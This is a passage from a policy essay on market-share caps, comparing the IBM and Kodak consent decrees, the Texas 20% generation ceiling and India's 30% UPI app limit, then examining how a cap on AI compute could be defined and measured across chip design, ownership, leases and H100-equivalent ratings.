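IBM came within two percentage points of its limit before it had to sell anything. Similar limits elsewhere have had different results. Kodak accepted a 50% limit on its capacity to process colour film in 1954, and by about 1968 it was developing less than 5% of the colour film it sold. Since 2002, Texas has limited any one company to 20% of generating capacity. In India, two payment apps remain above a 30% limit announced in 2020, and the body that set the limit has twice postponed the deadline for complying.

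### Kodak's colour laboratories

In the early 1950s, the price of a roll of Kodak colour film included developing by Kodak. Customers had to send the exposed film to one of nine Kodak plants, according to Time magazine, and waited two to three weeks for their prints. Kodak sold over 90% of the country's colour film. Few people would pay another firm to develop a roll when they had already paid Kodak, so Kodak also had over 90% of colour processing.

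The government settled with Kodak much faster than it did with IBM. *Antitrust in 1954* (Barnes 1955), a speech by the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, recounts that officials sent Kodak a draft complaint in July 1954 and had broad agreement by August. After 114 hours of talks in Washington, a court in Buffalo entered the consent decree on December 21, the same day the government filed the complaint.

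Section XII of Kodak's 1954 decree limited the company's capacity, as the federal judge Telesca (1994) described in his section-by-section review in *United States v. Eastman Kodak Co*. Seven years after the decree, Kodak had to divest any processing capacity above half the national total unless it could show that the decree's other terms had produced substantial competition. IBM's clause, written thirteen months after Kodak's, had the same percentage, the same seven-year period and a similar exit condition, so government lawyers probably used the Kodak decree as a model. IBM, however, could ask to be released after four years.

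Kodak's other obligations went further than IBM's obligation to help card makers. Kodak could no longer include processing in the price of film. It had to license its processes and machinery at reasonable royalties, sell the necessary chemicals, and hand over plans for its machines. Competitors could buy its technical manuals for $100, and the three on Kodacolor print film made a stack about a foot high. Kodak also had to send technical advisers to competitors' plants and let competitors tour its own plants up to four times a year.

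This instruction mattered because colour processing was difficult. Kodachrome, the slide film that made up most of Kodak's colour sales, did not contain the chemicals that formed its dyes, so the laboratory had to add them during development, under the supervision of engineers. Kodacolor had those chemicals in the film and was simpler to process, but Kodak was adjusting it almost daily, so a newcomer working only from a patent would have struggled to keep up.

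Donald Becker, who ran a photofinishing business at the time, told Telesca's court that competitors began to catch up within two or three years. Processing became faster and prices fell steadily. Quality took longer, and Colby Chandler, a former Kodak chief executive, thought that some outside laboratories began to match Kodak's only in the late 1960s or early 1970s. By about 1968, Kodak was processing less than 5% of its own film, according to *Brief for the United States* by Bingaman, Wood and colleagues.

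Kodak had an interest in calling the decree a success, because it was asking the court to end the decree. But Bingaman and colleagues, government lawyers arguing against Kodak, agreed that the decree had brought competition to photofinishing. The evidence on prices is also better for photofinishing than for punched cards.

How much the capacity limit contributed is less certain. The 5% figure measures film processed, not capacity, and dates from about seven years after the test. In 1961, the year the limit fell due, the court modified the decree after finding that Kodak had satisfied several of its provisions. The capacity clause was probably one of them, in which case Kodak avoided a compulsory sale. Fear of such a sale may have made Kodak less inclined to defend its position at first. That fear cannot explain why Kodak's share kept falling so far below half, since a company trying only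 to avoid divestiture could have stopped at 50%.

A better explanation is that Kodak's rivals already existed. Barnes cited a trade article on the Master Photo Finishers Association, which had 1,400 members, most of them working only in black and white. About 150 did some colour work, and the association's executive secretary expected 700 to 1,000 to be doing it within a year. That figure was a forecast, and Barnes was defending a settlement he had negotiated. Still, these firms had premises and staff, and drugstores already collected film for them. The decree gave them the other things they needed, which were Kodak's technology and customers who had not already paid Kodak for processing.

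From 1986, Kodak regained market share by buying photofinishing businesses, mostly through a joint venture called Qualex, which grew to 65 laboratories. By then the market included minilabs, small machines that developed film inside a shop in about an hour and cost as little as $40,000. In *United States v. Eastman Kodak Co*, the appeal judge Miner (1995) put Qualex's share at more than 70% of wholesale processing, the work that large laboratories did for shops, but only about 30% of all photofinishing.

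If the 50% limit had still applied, the outcome would have depended on which of these markets the court used. Wholesale laboratories processed 36% of American film in 1992, so Qualex's 70% share of their work was about 25% of all processing. Qualex would have been far over the limit in wholesale processing but well under it in all processing. Both courts used the broader market and ended what remained of the decree. In November 1995 the Justice Department decided not to appeal further, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ends Longstanding Restraints Against Kodak*.

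### The Texas ceiling on power plants

The Texas limit is closer to a true market-share cap, because it applies to every company and does not lapse after a test. In 1999 the state legislature voted to open the retail electricity market to competition. Since January 2002, when most customers could first choose their supplier, the Texas Utilities Code has barred any power generation company from owning and controlling more than 20% of the installed capacity that is located in a power region or can deliver electricity to it. The most important region is ERCOT, the grid that serves most of the state.

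A company cannot escape the ceiling by showing that the market has become competitive, but it can leave some capacity out of its count. The law adds together the capacity of a company and its affiliates, then subtracts capacity whose output the company had to auction to others when the market opened. A company whose affiliated utility had held more than 27% of a region's capacity at the start of 1999 could also leave out certain old plants in areas with poor air quality if it committed to cleaning them up. The legislature evidently wrote the rule with the largest owner's position in mind.

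Texas also solved a problem that the IBM decree had left open, which was how to get capacity figures for a company's rivals. Everyone who owns generating plants and sells electricity in the state must report their capacity to the Public Utility Commission, the state regulator.

Companies whose share was over 20% when the market opened had to file a plan for reducing their market power. They could sell plants or exchange them for plants in another region. They could also keep a plant and sell the right to its capacity to an unrelated company for at least four years. The seller would still run the plant, but the buyer would decide how to sell the electricity. A regulator could therefore reduce a company's share without shutting down any equipment.

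Because the ceiling is permanent, it also limits how fast a large company can grow. Suppose a company has 20 units out of 100 and its rivals build *b* more. The amount *a* that it can add must satisfy

(20 + *a*) / (100 + *a* + *b*) ≤ 0.2

so *a* can be at most *b*/4. The company can build one new plant for every four of the same size that its rivals build. IBM faced no such restriction on plain cards after 1963.

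A company limited to a 20% share of capacity can still have a great deal of power over prices when electricity is short. If a region has 100 gigawatts of working capacity and demand reaches 90, the rivals of a company with 15 gigawatts can supply only 85. The company could then demand a very high price for the last five gigawatts, even though its 15% share is below the 20% ceiling. On a mild day with demand at 60, its rivals could meet all the demand and it would have no such advantage.

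A permanent ceiling has no final test that would produce a figure comparable to IBM's 51.6%. A company that stays below 20% may be holding back because of the law, or it may never have wanted to build more. The Texas rule is therefore more useful as an example of how to write and monitor a limit than as evidence of what a limit achieves.

### India's limit on payment apps

India's Unified Payments Interface, or UPI, lets people send money between bank accounts using a phone app. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the network, while companies such as PhonePe and Google compete to provide the apps. In November 2020 NPCI announced that no outside company's app could handle more than 30% of UPI payments. Each app's share is calculated on a rolling basis from the number of payments in the preceding three months, regardless of their value.

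Apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply. NPCI extended the deadline by two years in December 2022 and by another two in December 2024, to December 31, 2026. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) reported on November 30 that a third extension was likely but not decided. A person familiar with the matter expected any new extension to be shorter than the earlier ones.

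| App | October 2024 | October 2026 | Change | Still above the limit by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% | −2.6 points | 15.1 points |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% | −5.5 points | 1.9 points |
| All others | 14.9% | 23.0% | +8.1 points | n/a |

The smaller apps increased their combined share by more than half in two years. If Google Pay keeps losing share at its recent pace, it will reach 30% in about eight months. PhonePe, at its own recent pace, would need more than eleven years. A short extension might therefore be enough for Google Pay but would make little difference to PhonePe. NPCI might also raise the limit, but even at 40%, PhonePe would have to lose another five points, which would take about four years at that pace.

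The immediate reason for the delay is that smaller apps have not received the income they expected from a fee on merchants, which they could have spent on attracting customers. In October India postponed a planned fee on large UPI payments until after Diwali in early November, as VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026) reported, and it had still not taken effect at the end of that month. Business Standard's source said that the fee would have made the decision on the limit easier.

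PhonePe's leaders dispute the need for a limit. Sameer Nigam, its chief executive, argues that PhonePe's size does not stop anyone from entering the market, because UPI has 450 million users and another 600 million people still to reach. His co-founder Rahul Chari says that users can easily substitute one app for another and that the risk to the system from relying on one app is "a solved engineering problem". Both have an obvious interest in saying so, but the growth of the smaller apps partly supports Nigam's argument. Chari's argument is weaker for customers with only one app installed, who cannot immediately switch to another if it fails at the till.

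If NPCI does enforce the limit, an app that reaches 30% must stop signing up new users, but its existing customers can keep making payments. This avoids most of the disruption, but it would reduce a large share very slowly. If PhonePe's existing customers kept making the same number of payments, total UPI payments would have to grow by half before its share fell from 45.1% to 30%. On Nigam's figure of 450 million users, that would take roughly 225 million new users making payments as often as the existing ones, none of them through PhonePe. It would take even longer if PhonePe's customers also made payments more often.

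### Moving capacity and moving customers

| Limit | What counted | Where | When | Way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 50% | Card-making capacity | United States | End of 1962 | Proof of competition, until the 1963 order removed it | 51.6%, then 50% after a sale |
| Kodak, 50% | Colour-processing capacity | United States | December 1961 | Proof of substantial competition | Under 5% of its own film by about 1968 |
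| Texas, 20% | Installed generating capacity | Each power region | Continuously since 2002 | None for a competitive market | No final test |
| UPI, 30% | Number of payments over three months | India's UPI network | End of 2022, later 2024, later 2026 | Two postponements so far | PhonePe 45.1%, Google Pay 31.9% |

Equipment is easier to transfer than customers. When IBM was over its limit, it could sell a press to another printer, which changed the percentage that day without card users having to do anything. PhonePe has nothing equivalent to sell, because it could hand over servers and software and still keep all its payments as long as people kept opening its app. NPCI can influence which app new users choose, but it would have to interfere with existing users to get PhonePe below 30% quickly.

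The two kinds of limit also give firms opposite incentives before the deadline. IBM had reason to buy fewer presses, because it would have to give up part of any increase. An app that expects a ban on new sign-ups can keep all its existing customers, so its best strategy is to recruit as many as possible before the ban begins, and each postponement gives it more time to do so. Even so, PhonePe's share has fallen slightly, perhaps more because of its rivals' efforts than because of the limit.

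A limit can still work when customers choose freely, as Kodak's case shows. Photographers could decide where to send each new roll of film, and they left Kodak in large numbers once they no longer had to pay it in advance. NPCI has no similar obstacle to remove, because UPI users can already switch apps easily. Rival photofinishers could also support themselves by charging for their work, while small UPI apps are still waiting for the merchant fee. Customers will move when an artificial obstacle to leaving is removed and a rival can afford to serve them. A percentage limit does not by itself create either condition.

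There is little evidence on enforcement because the limits that worked as planned required little divestiture. IBM had to sell about 3% of its presses, and Kodak probably did not have to sell any laboratories. Neither case shows whether a court would have forced a company with an 80% share to sell a large part of its business. United Shoe Machinery was forced to sell about a third of its assets, which shows that judges will order a large divestiture in some circumstances, but the company had lost at trial and its decree did not set a fixed percentage in advance.

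NPCI is in a harder position. When it last extended the deadline, the two apps above the limit together handled about 85% of all payments, so strict enforcement would have affected most of the network's users. A source told Business Standard of concerns about inconveniencing consumers, although the lack of a merchant fee seems to have mattered at least as much this year. NPCI can also change its own deadline, whereas IBM and Kodak needed a judge to alter theirs. A regulator with that freedom will be tempted to wait when the largest firms are far above the limit, which is when the limit would have the most effect.

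AI compute has features of both kinds of market. Chips and data centres are physical equipment that one company can sell to another, but many of them are running customers' work. The Texas option of selling rights to capacity could reduce an owner's control without moving the machines or interrupting that work. It would not help a company meet a limit on the share of AI use that passes through its products, because its users, like PhonePe's, would have to choose to go elsewhere.

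## Which firm's share would be limited

The 1956 decree needed only one percentage limit because IBM both made and sold its cards. In AI compute, a different company leads at almost every stage. At the end of 2025, a 50% limit on chip designers would have applied to Nvidia, but the same limit on chip owners or users would not have applied to any company.

Fairly complete figures exist only up to the end of 2025, and they go out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year, so most of the capacity in place at the end of 2026 will probably be less than a year old.

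### Shares at each stage

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One H100e is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), or about 65% of the total. Google's TPUs made up just under 20%.

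Nvidia's share of new chips was almost the same, so it was roughly holding its position. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, it shipped 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the five designers counted. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about 60%, which would still be about ten points over a 50% limit.

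Epoch AI began counting Nvidia's chips in 2022, Google's in 2023 and other designers' in 2024. Nvidia therefore has 100% of the 2022 total in the published data, although Google had been making TPUs since 2015. Nvidia's share later falls by a third, partly because Epoch added other companies' chips to the count. If a limit on Nvidia had an exit condition like IBM's, Nvidia's lawyers could present the whole fall as proof of growing competition.

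Fabrication is even more concentrated. TSMC makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that Broadcom orders Google's TPUs from TSMC too. Huawei relies mostly on Chinese factories. If the other four designers used TSMC for everything, TSMC made about 97% of the new capacity in Voronoi's count. Its share of advanced packaging is very probably above half. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, so the largest must have at least a third of the market. SK Hynix has led that market and may well have over 50% of it, depending on whether a regulator counts revenue or gigabytes.

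The 1956 decree counted only presses in the United States. A rule that counted only chip factories in the United States would leave out most of TSMC's capacity, which is in Taiwan, and TSMC might still have nearly all of the small amount of capacity it did count.

Ownership is more evenly divided. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to Epoch AI totals reproduced by longform.social. Epoch AI calculates that these five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024. But they compete with one another, and a limit on a single firm's share would apply to each of them separately. Excluding Chinese companies, which owned just over 5%, would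 raise Google's share only to about 26%.

The largest users have even smaller shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.62 million. New chips take time to install, so fewer were running than had been sold. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used 22% of them. If it took two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the three firms used 30%.

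| Stage | Largest firm | Its share around the end of 2025 | Caught by a 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | About 65% | Nvidia |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Roughly 97% of new capacity | TSMC |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Very probably over half | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | At least a third, perhaps over half | Possibly SK Hynix |
| Ownership | Google | About 25% | Nobody |
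| Use | Probably OpenAI | 11% to 15% | Nobody |

A lower limit would apply to more firms. At 20%, the figure Texas uses for power plants, Google would be over the limit as an owner and very close to it as a designer. A limit on users would have to be near 10% to apply to anyone, and the estimates are too rough to enforce a limit at that level. OpenAI's figure could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e and DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it is not certain which is larger.

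### Leases and cloud contracts

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By June 30 it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). A limit based on ownership would barely apply to Anthropic, although it is one of the world's largest users of AI compute. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, but anyone setting a legal limit would need to consider what the contracts let each side do.

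Some of these contracts are very hard to leave. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its minimum with Google through July 2033 was about $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion in an amended one, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Its deals with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, are easier to leave because, after the first months of 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

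A regulator could count rented capacity as the customer's if the customer has exclusive use of it for a minimum period and the owner cannot take it back. The Texas electricity law sets that period at four years. By that standard, capacity that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had set aside for Anthropic would count as Anthropic's, while SpaceXAI's capacity would still count as SpaceXAI's. But the contracts set minimum spending in dollars, so the regulator would also need to know which chips the money reserved.

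The chips' owner keeps some power even under a long contract. In its filing, Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers are also competitors and could put their own computing needs first (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A regulator that shared this concern might prefer to leave the chips in the owner's total. It could also set separate limits for owners and users and count each chip once under each limit, as long as it never added the two totals together.

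Legal title can mean almost nothing when the owner exists only to hold the equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company called AI XPV Platform that is borrowing up to $34.5 billion, mostly guaranteed by Broadcom, to buy racks of TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. If ownership alone counted, a firm above the limit could sell its chips to several such companies, rent them back and keep using them. The 1956 decree would not have prevented this, because it covered only subsidiaries in which IBM held more than half of the voting stock. An AI rule would have to count leased equipment toward the share of the company that directs its use. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease, and the capacity would then count toward Broadcom's share.

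Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and it is debatable whose total that compute belongs in. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts. Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts them in Anthropic's total. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used this way and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's. The choice could change either developer's total by 10% to 25%. For a legal limit, the better test is probably who could switch the chips to other work, such as training a new model. If the limit followed the accounts instead, two companies could move capacity from one total to the other by changing how they split the revenue.

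### Chips designed in-house

Google owns the most AI compute, and Epoch AI attributes its lead to its TPUs, which it designs itself. TPUs account for almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100 equivalents. A regulator limiting chip designers' shares would have to decide whether chips that a company makes for its own use count as part of the market.

Nvidia's share depends heavily on whether the market includes chips that their makers rent out rather than sell. Through 2025, Google and Amazon kept their chips in their own data centres and rented out computing time. Excluding those chips from Voronoi's figures for the last quarter leaves only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and raises Nvidia's share from 65.5% to 89%. The judges in Kodak's case faced a similar choice between counting only wholesale processing and counting all photofinishing.

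A good argument for including in-house chips is that a company that makes them for itself can start selling them, as Google has done. Parekh relays reports from October 2026 that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, and Oracle will rent them out from 2027. Each TPU that Google sells still counts towards its share as a designer but no longer towards its share as an owner. Epoch AI credited every TPU to Google through 2025 and plans to revisit this now that outsiders are buying them.

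The designer can also be hard to identify. Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU, while Broadcom turns it into a physical design and arranges production. Broadcom is also working with OpenAI on a chip. If the rule credited Broadcom with every chip it helped design, Google's share would disappear and Broadcom's would combine the chips of two competing companies. Crediting the firm that decides who may buy the chip would avoid this.

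### Minority stakes, loans and licences

Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, one of their largest customers. Their agreements limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own limit. Neither stake would meet the 1956 test, which required ownership of more than half the voting stock.

The suppliers' influence comes from financing terms and credit as well as shares. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in instalments that depend on how much computing capacity is in place. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent on chips. Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI and in August agreed to more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, which will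 use only Nvidia's chips.

Treating every investor as an owner would go too far, since the same chips would then count towards Amazon's total, Google's and perhaps Microsoft's. A better rule would depend on specific powers, such as a veto over which supplier the customer uses or a right to take over its chips if it defaults. A simple percentage would be easier to apply but also easier to avoid. Amazon, for example, still has $6.2 billion at stake in Anthropic as old loans, which did not convert into shares because that would have taken Amazon above 12%.

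Under a 50% limit, these distinctions would not yet have mattered for Google. Even if all of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 had counted as Google's, Google's share would have risen from 25% to at most 31%. The distinctions would matter much more under a 30% limit.

Licensing deals can have much the same effect as a merger without changing ownership. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and other senior staff, while Groq remained a separate company. A rule could treat such a deal as a purchase, and count the smaller firm's sales as the buyer's, if the buyer hires most of the people who would have designed the smaller firm's next product. If the smaller firm has few sales, this would hardly change the buyer's share. But the market loses a possible future competitor, and measures of present capacity cannot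 show that loss, so a regulator would need to review these deals when they happen.

### Which stage resembles the card

A limit on AI chip designers would apply to Nvidia's main business, whereas the decree limited a side business that brought in about a fifth of IBM's revenue. According to Epoch AI, data-centre products have made up more than 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024. In the first three quarters of its 2026 financial year, about 84% of data-centre revenue came from computing products, which are almost entirely hardware. The limit would therefore cover roughly two-thirds or more of Nvidia's sales, so it would be closer to a limit on IBM's tabulators than to the one on its cards.

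Rented computing time is the closest equivalent to a card in how customers use it. Every training run needs new hours of chip time, much as every new record needed a new card. A customer can buy its next hours from another seller if its software runs on that seller's chips. Anthropic, for example, already uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips. A limit on the companies that own and rent out compute would most closely repeat the 1956 choice, because Nvidia could keep supplying all of them.

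At 50%, however, that limit would have no effect. Lowering it below 25% would first restrict Google, which is also Nvidia's largest rival in chip design. If Google complied by selling TPUs to other data-centre owners, those owners would have an alternative to Nvidia, but if it built fewer TPUs, Nvidia's share would rise.

Nvidia also has a side business of about the right size, selling the switches and cables that connect its processors. This networking equipment brought in $20.4 billion of the $131.4 billion in data-centre revenue for those three quarters, or about 16%. A limit on it would not apply to the processors, just as the decree's limit on cards did not apply to IBM's machines, and Nvidia could make up much of the loss by raising processor prices. Its computing revenue was 5.4 times its networking revenue, so a 5% price rise on computing products would bring in about 27% of the value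 of networking sales, provided customers bought as many as before.

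## How AI capacity would be measured

The 1963 order counted cards per hour at a press's rated speed, and the nearest equivalent for an AI chip is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second. But card presses all made much the same product, while AI chips with the same rating can differ greatly in how much useful work they do. With some current chips, switching between reasonable measures would change a supplier's share from 55% to 44%.

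### Rated speed in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The 1,979 trillion is the H100's own rating. Nvidia rates its current chip, Rubin, at 17,500 trillion, so each Rubin counts as 8.8 H100e.

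"Eight-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number. Using fewer bits makes the chip faster but less precise. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the major developers now train and run their models that way. On most chips, halving the bits doubles the speed, so the choice seldom affects how chips compare. Rubin is an exception. At 16 bits, its speed falls to 4,000 trillion operations a second, less than a quarter of its 8-bit speed, and it would count as about 4 H100e.

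Comparing speeds measured at different precisions can also exaggerate an improvement. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* advertises that a pod, or group of linked chips, of the new TPU 8t has nearly three times the computing performance of a pod of the previous generation, Ironwood. The 8t pod's 9,600 chips have a combined 4-bit speed 2.8 times the 8-bit speed of an Ironwood pod. If both ran at 8 bits, the 8t pod would be about 1.4 times as fast. A court order would therefore have to specify the precision.

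Some chipmakers publish too little data for their chips to be rated reliably. For the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Chinese company Cambricon, Epoch AI found an 8-bit speed figure that puts it at 0.26 H100e. A 16-bit figure from another report would put it at about 0.35 H100e, if the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits, as is usual.

Chip prices differ too much for dollar sales to be a good measure of capacity, although using them would avoid these conversions. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU, which provides 2.3 H100e, while Nvidia's GB200 sells for roughly $33,000 to $42,000 and provides about 2.5. If Google and Nvidia each supplied the same number of H100e with these chips, Nvidia's would account for about 74% of the spending. The two prices are also not really comparable, because Google's is what it pays its supplier, Broadcom, for chips Google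 designed itself.

### Memory, networks and a worked comparison

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch them. An Nvidia Rubin chip can perform about 1,800 4-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Training usually gives the chip plenty of arithmetic to do for each byte, and Epoch AI considers H100-equivalents (H100e) most accurate for measuring training capacity. But when running a finished model, the chip must reread the model's parameters for each new piece of text, so its arithmetic units may spend much of their time waiting for data.

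H100e ignores the amount of memory too. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e.

Networks matter because a large model runs on many chips at once. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the two versions of Google's chip. In the 8t, meant mainly for training, each chip connects to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. The 8i, meant mainly for running models, uses a different layout that cuts the longest route between any two of 1,024 chips from 16 steps to 7. The H100e score doesn't count these connections, so the same chips would have the same score if they were unconnected.

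Rated speed can therefore understate an improvement. Rubin's 8-bit speed is about 3.5 times that of the GB200, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a large model with a quarter as many chips and produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt when running models. These projections come from the seller, but better memory and networking could explain some of the gain beyond rated speed.

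To see how much the choice of measure could matter under a 50% limit, suppose Nvidia sells 1 million Rubins and Google, the only other supplier, sells 2.8 million TPUs. The table shows Nvidia's share if Google's chips are all 8t and if they are all 8i.

| Measure | Rubin | TPU 8t | Nvidia's share against 8t | TPU 8i | Nvidia's share against 8i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 35,000 | 12,600 | 49.8% | 10,100 | 55.3% |
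| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 19,200 | 6,528 | 51.2% | 8,601 | 44.4% |
| Memory size (gigabytes) | 288 | 216 | 32.3% | 288 | 26.3% |

The comparison uses 4-bit speed because Google published no 8-bit figure for these chips. Google says 4-bit arithmetic doubles the 8t's speed. It also doubles Rubin's, so the 8t result would be the same at 8 bits.

Compared with Google's 8t, Nvidia is just under the limit if capacity is measured by speed and just over it if measured by bandwidth. Compared with the 8i, Nvidia is clearly over by speed and clearly under by bandwidth, and the two measures would disagree whenever Google sold between about 2.2 and 3.5 million chips. The difference of 11 percentage points is about as large as the gap between a 50% limit and the 60% share that Nvidia held in late 2026.

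The maker's own rating may also need checking. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion operations a second for Rubin when running models, a figure that depends on the chip skipping some of the zeros in its calculations. Using that number instead of 35,000 would raise Nvidia's share against the 8t from 49.8% to 58.6%. Ratings can also change. At Rubin's launch, Tom's Hardware reported its memory bandwidth as 22,000 gigabytes a second, about 15% more than Nvidia's current figure.

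Peak speed is probably the best single measure for limiting training capacity. A limit that also covered running models would need a second test based on bandwidth, much as the 1963 order tested special-feature cards separately. In either case, the court should choose the measure well before the test date. IBM's order defined capacity two weeks after the date to which the definition applied, and a similar delay with AI chips could let lawyers push for whichever measure gave the result they wanted. If the court chose many years ahead, however, the industry might by the test date have moved to a precision that the court had not foreseen.

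### Which chips make up the total

Even counting chips requires defining what counts as one chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, and Huang counted each piece as a GPU, so the usual count of one GPU per package would be 3 million.

The next choice is whether to count chips sold or chips operating. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, depending on how long installation took. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year.

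If every company installs chips at the same pace, each company's share is the same whether we count chips sold or chips operating. Google owned about 5 million of the 20 million H100e sold and, after a one-quarter delay, about 4 million of the 16 million operating, or 25% of each. The shares differ if one company installs faster. Suppose a company had bought 9 million of the 20 million and installed 8.5 million, while its slower rivals had installed 7.5 million of their 11 million. It would have 45% of the chips sold and 53% of those operating.

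A test based on operating chips would penalise a company for installing chips quickly, and would let a company near the limit leave new chips uninstalled until after the test date. The 1963 order avoided this problem by counting idle presses, and an AI rule could do the same by counting delivered chips.

"Delivered" would need a definition too. Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, before they reach a data centre. In February 2026 Amazon said 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or operating. Amazon also did not make clear whether the figure was for the end of 2025 or the day of the announcement.

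Chip retirement makes little difference for now because so much of the stock is new. Epoch AI does not subtract old chips, although it thinks they probably last between three and six years. If owners had scrapped a million H100e of Nvidia's oldest chips by the end of 2025, Nvidia's share would have fallen from 65% to about 63%. That difference could matter to a firm close to the limit, so a rule should count each chip until the owner proves that it has sold or destroyed the chip.

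An American company can train a model in a foreign data centre, so a limit on American capacity alone, like the one in the 1956 decree, would encourage companies over the limit to build abroad. Counting capacity worldwide would remove that incentive. It would also include projects such as the Japanese data centre for which Nvidia is supplying 27,500 Rubin chips, equivalent to about 240,000 H100s. But an American court could not easily make foreign companies disclose what they own.

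Some AI capacity will stay hidden. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip production range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China. Its sales database also omits smaller chip families, including those Meta and Microsoft make for themselves. Epoch AI thinks these omitted families probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

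A count that misses some capacity overstates the share of every company in it. If the count misses 10% of the world's AI compute, a company with a measured share of 55% actually has 49.5%. So a company just over the limit would have good reason to argue, perhaps correctly, that its rivals owned secret chips.

Electricity use offers a partial check, since a large data centre's demand for power is hard to hide. But the amount of computing one megawatt supports varies widely depending on the chips. Epoch AI estimates about 750 H100e per megawatt for Amazon's Trainium2 and 945 for a mix of Nvidia chips like OpenAI's at the end of 2025. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin chips imply more than 3,500 per megawatt. Power readings could therefore expose a large undeclared site, but they could not establish its owner's share of AI capacity to within a few percentage points.

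### Errors near the limit

Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Suppose the central estimate for one company is 10 million H100e, and its rivals are known to have exactly 10 million combined. The company's estimated share is 50%, with an interval of 40% to 60%. If the rivals' total is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the interval widens to 36% to 64%.

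On those assumptions, a company's estimated share would have to reach about 64% before the whole interval lay above a 50% limit. Nvidia's 65% share at the end of 2025 would barely have met that threshold, and its more recent 60% would not. Epoch AI is more confident in its estimates for Nvidia than for other designers, so the real interval is probably narrower. A small error could still matter, because IBM was so close to its limit that undercounting its rivals' presses by 7% would have changed the result.

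Public estimates of AI chip numbers have been substantially wrong. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. Epoch AI also published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut it to 1.4 million after Amazon's announcement.

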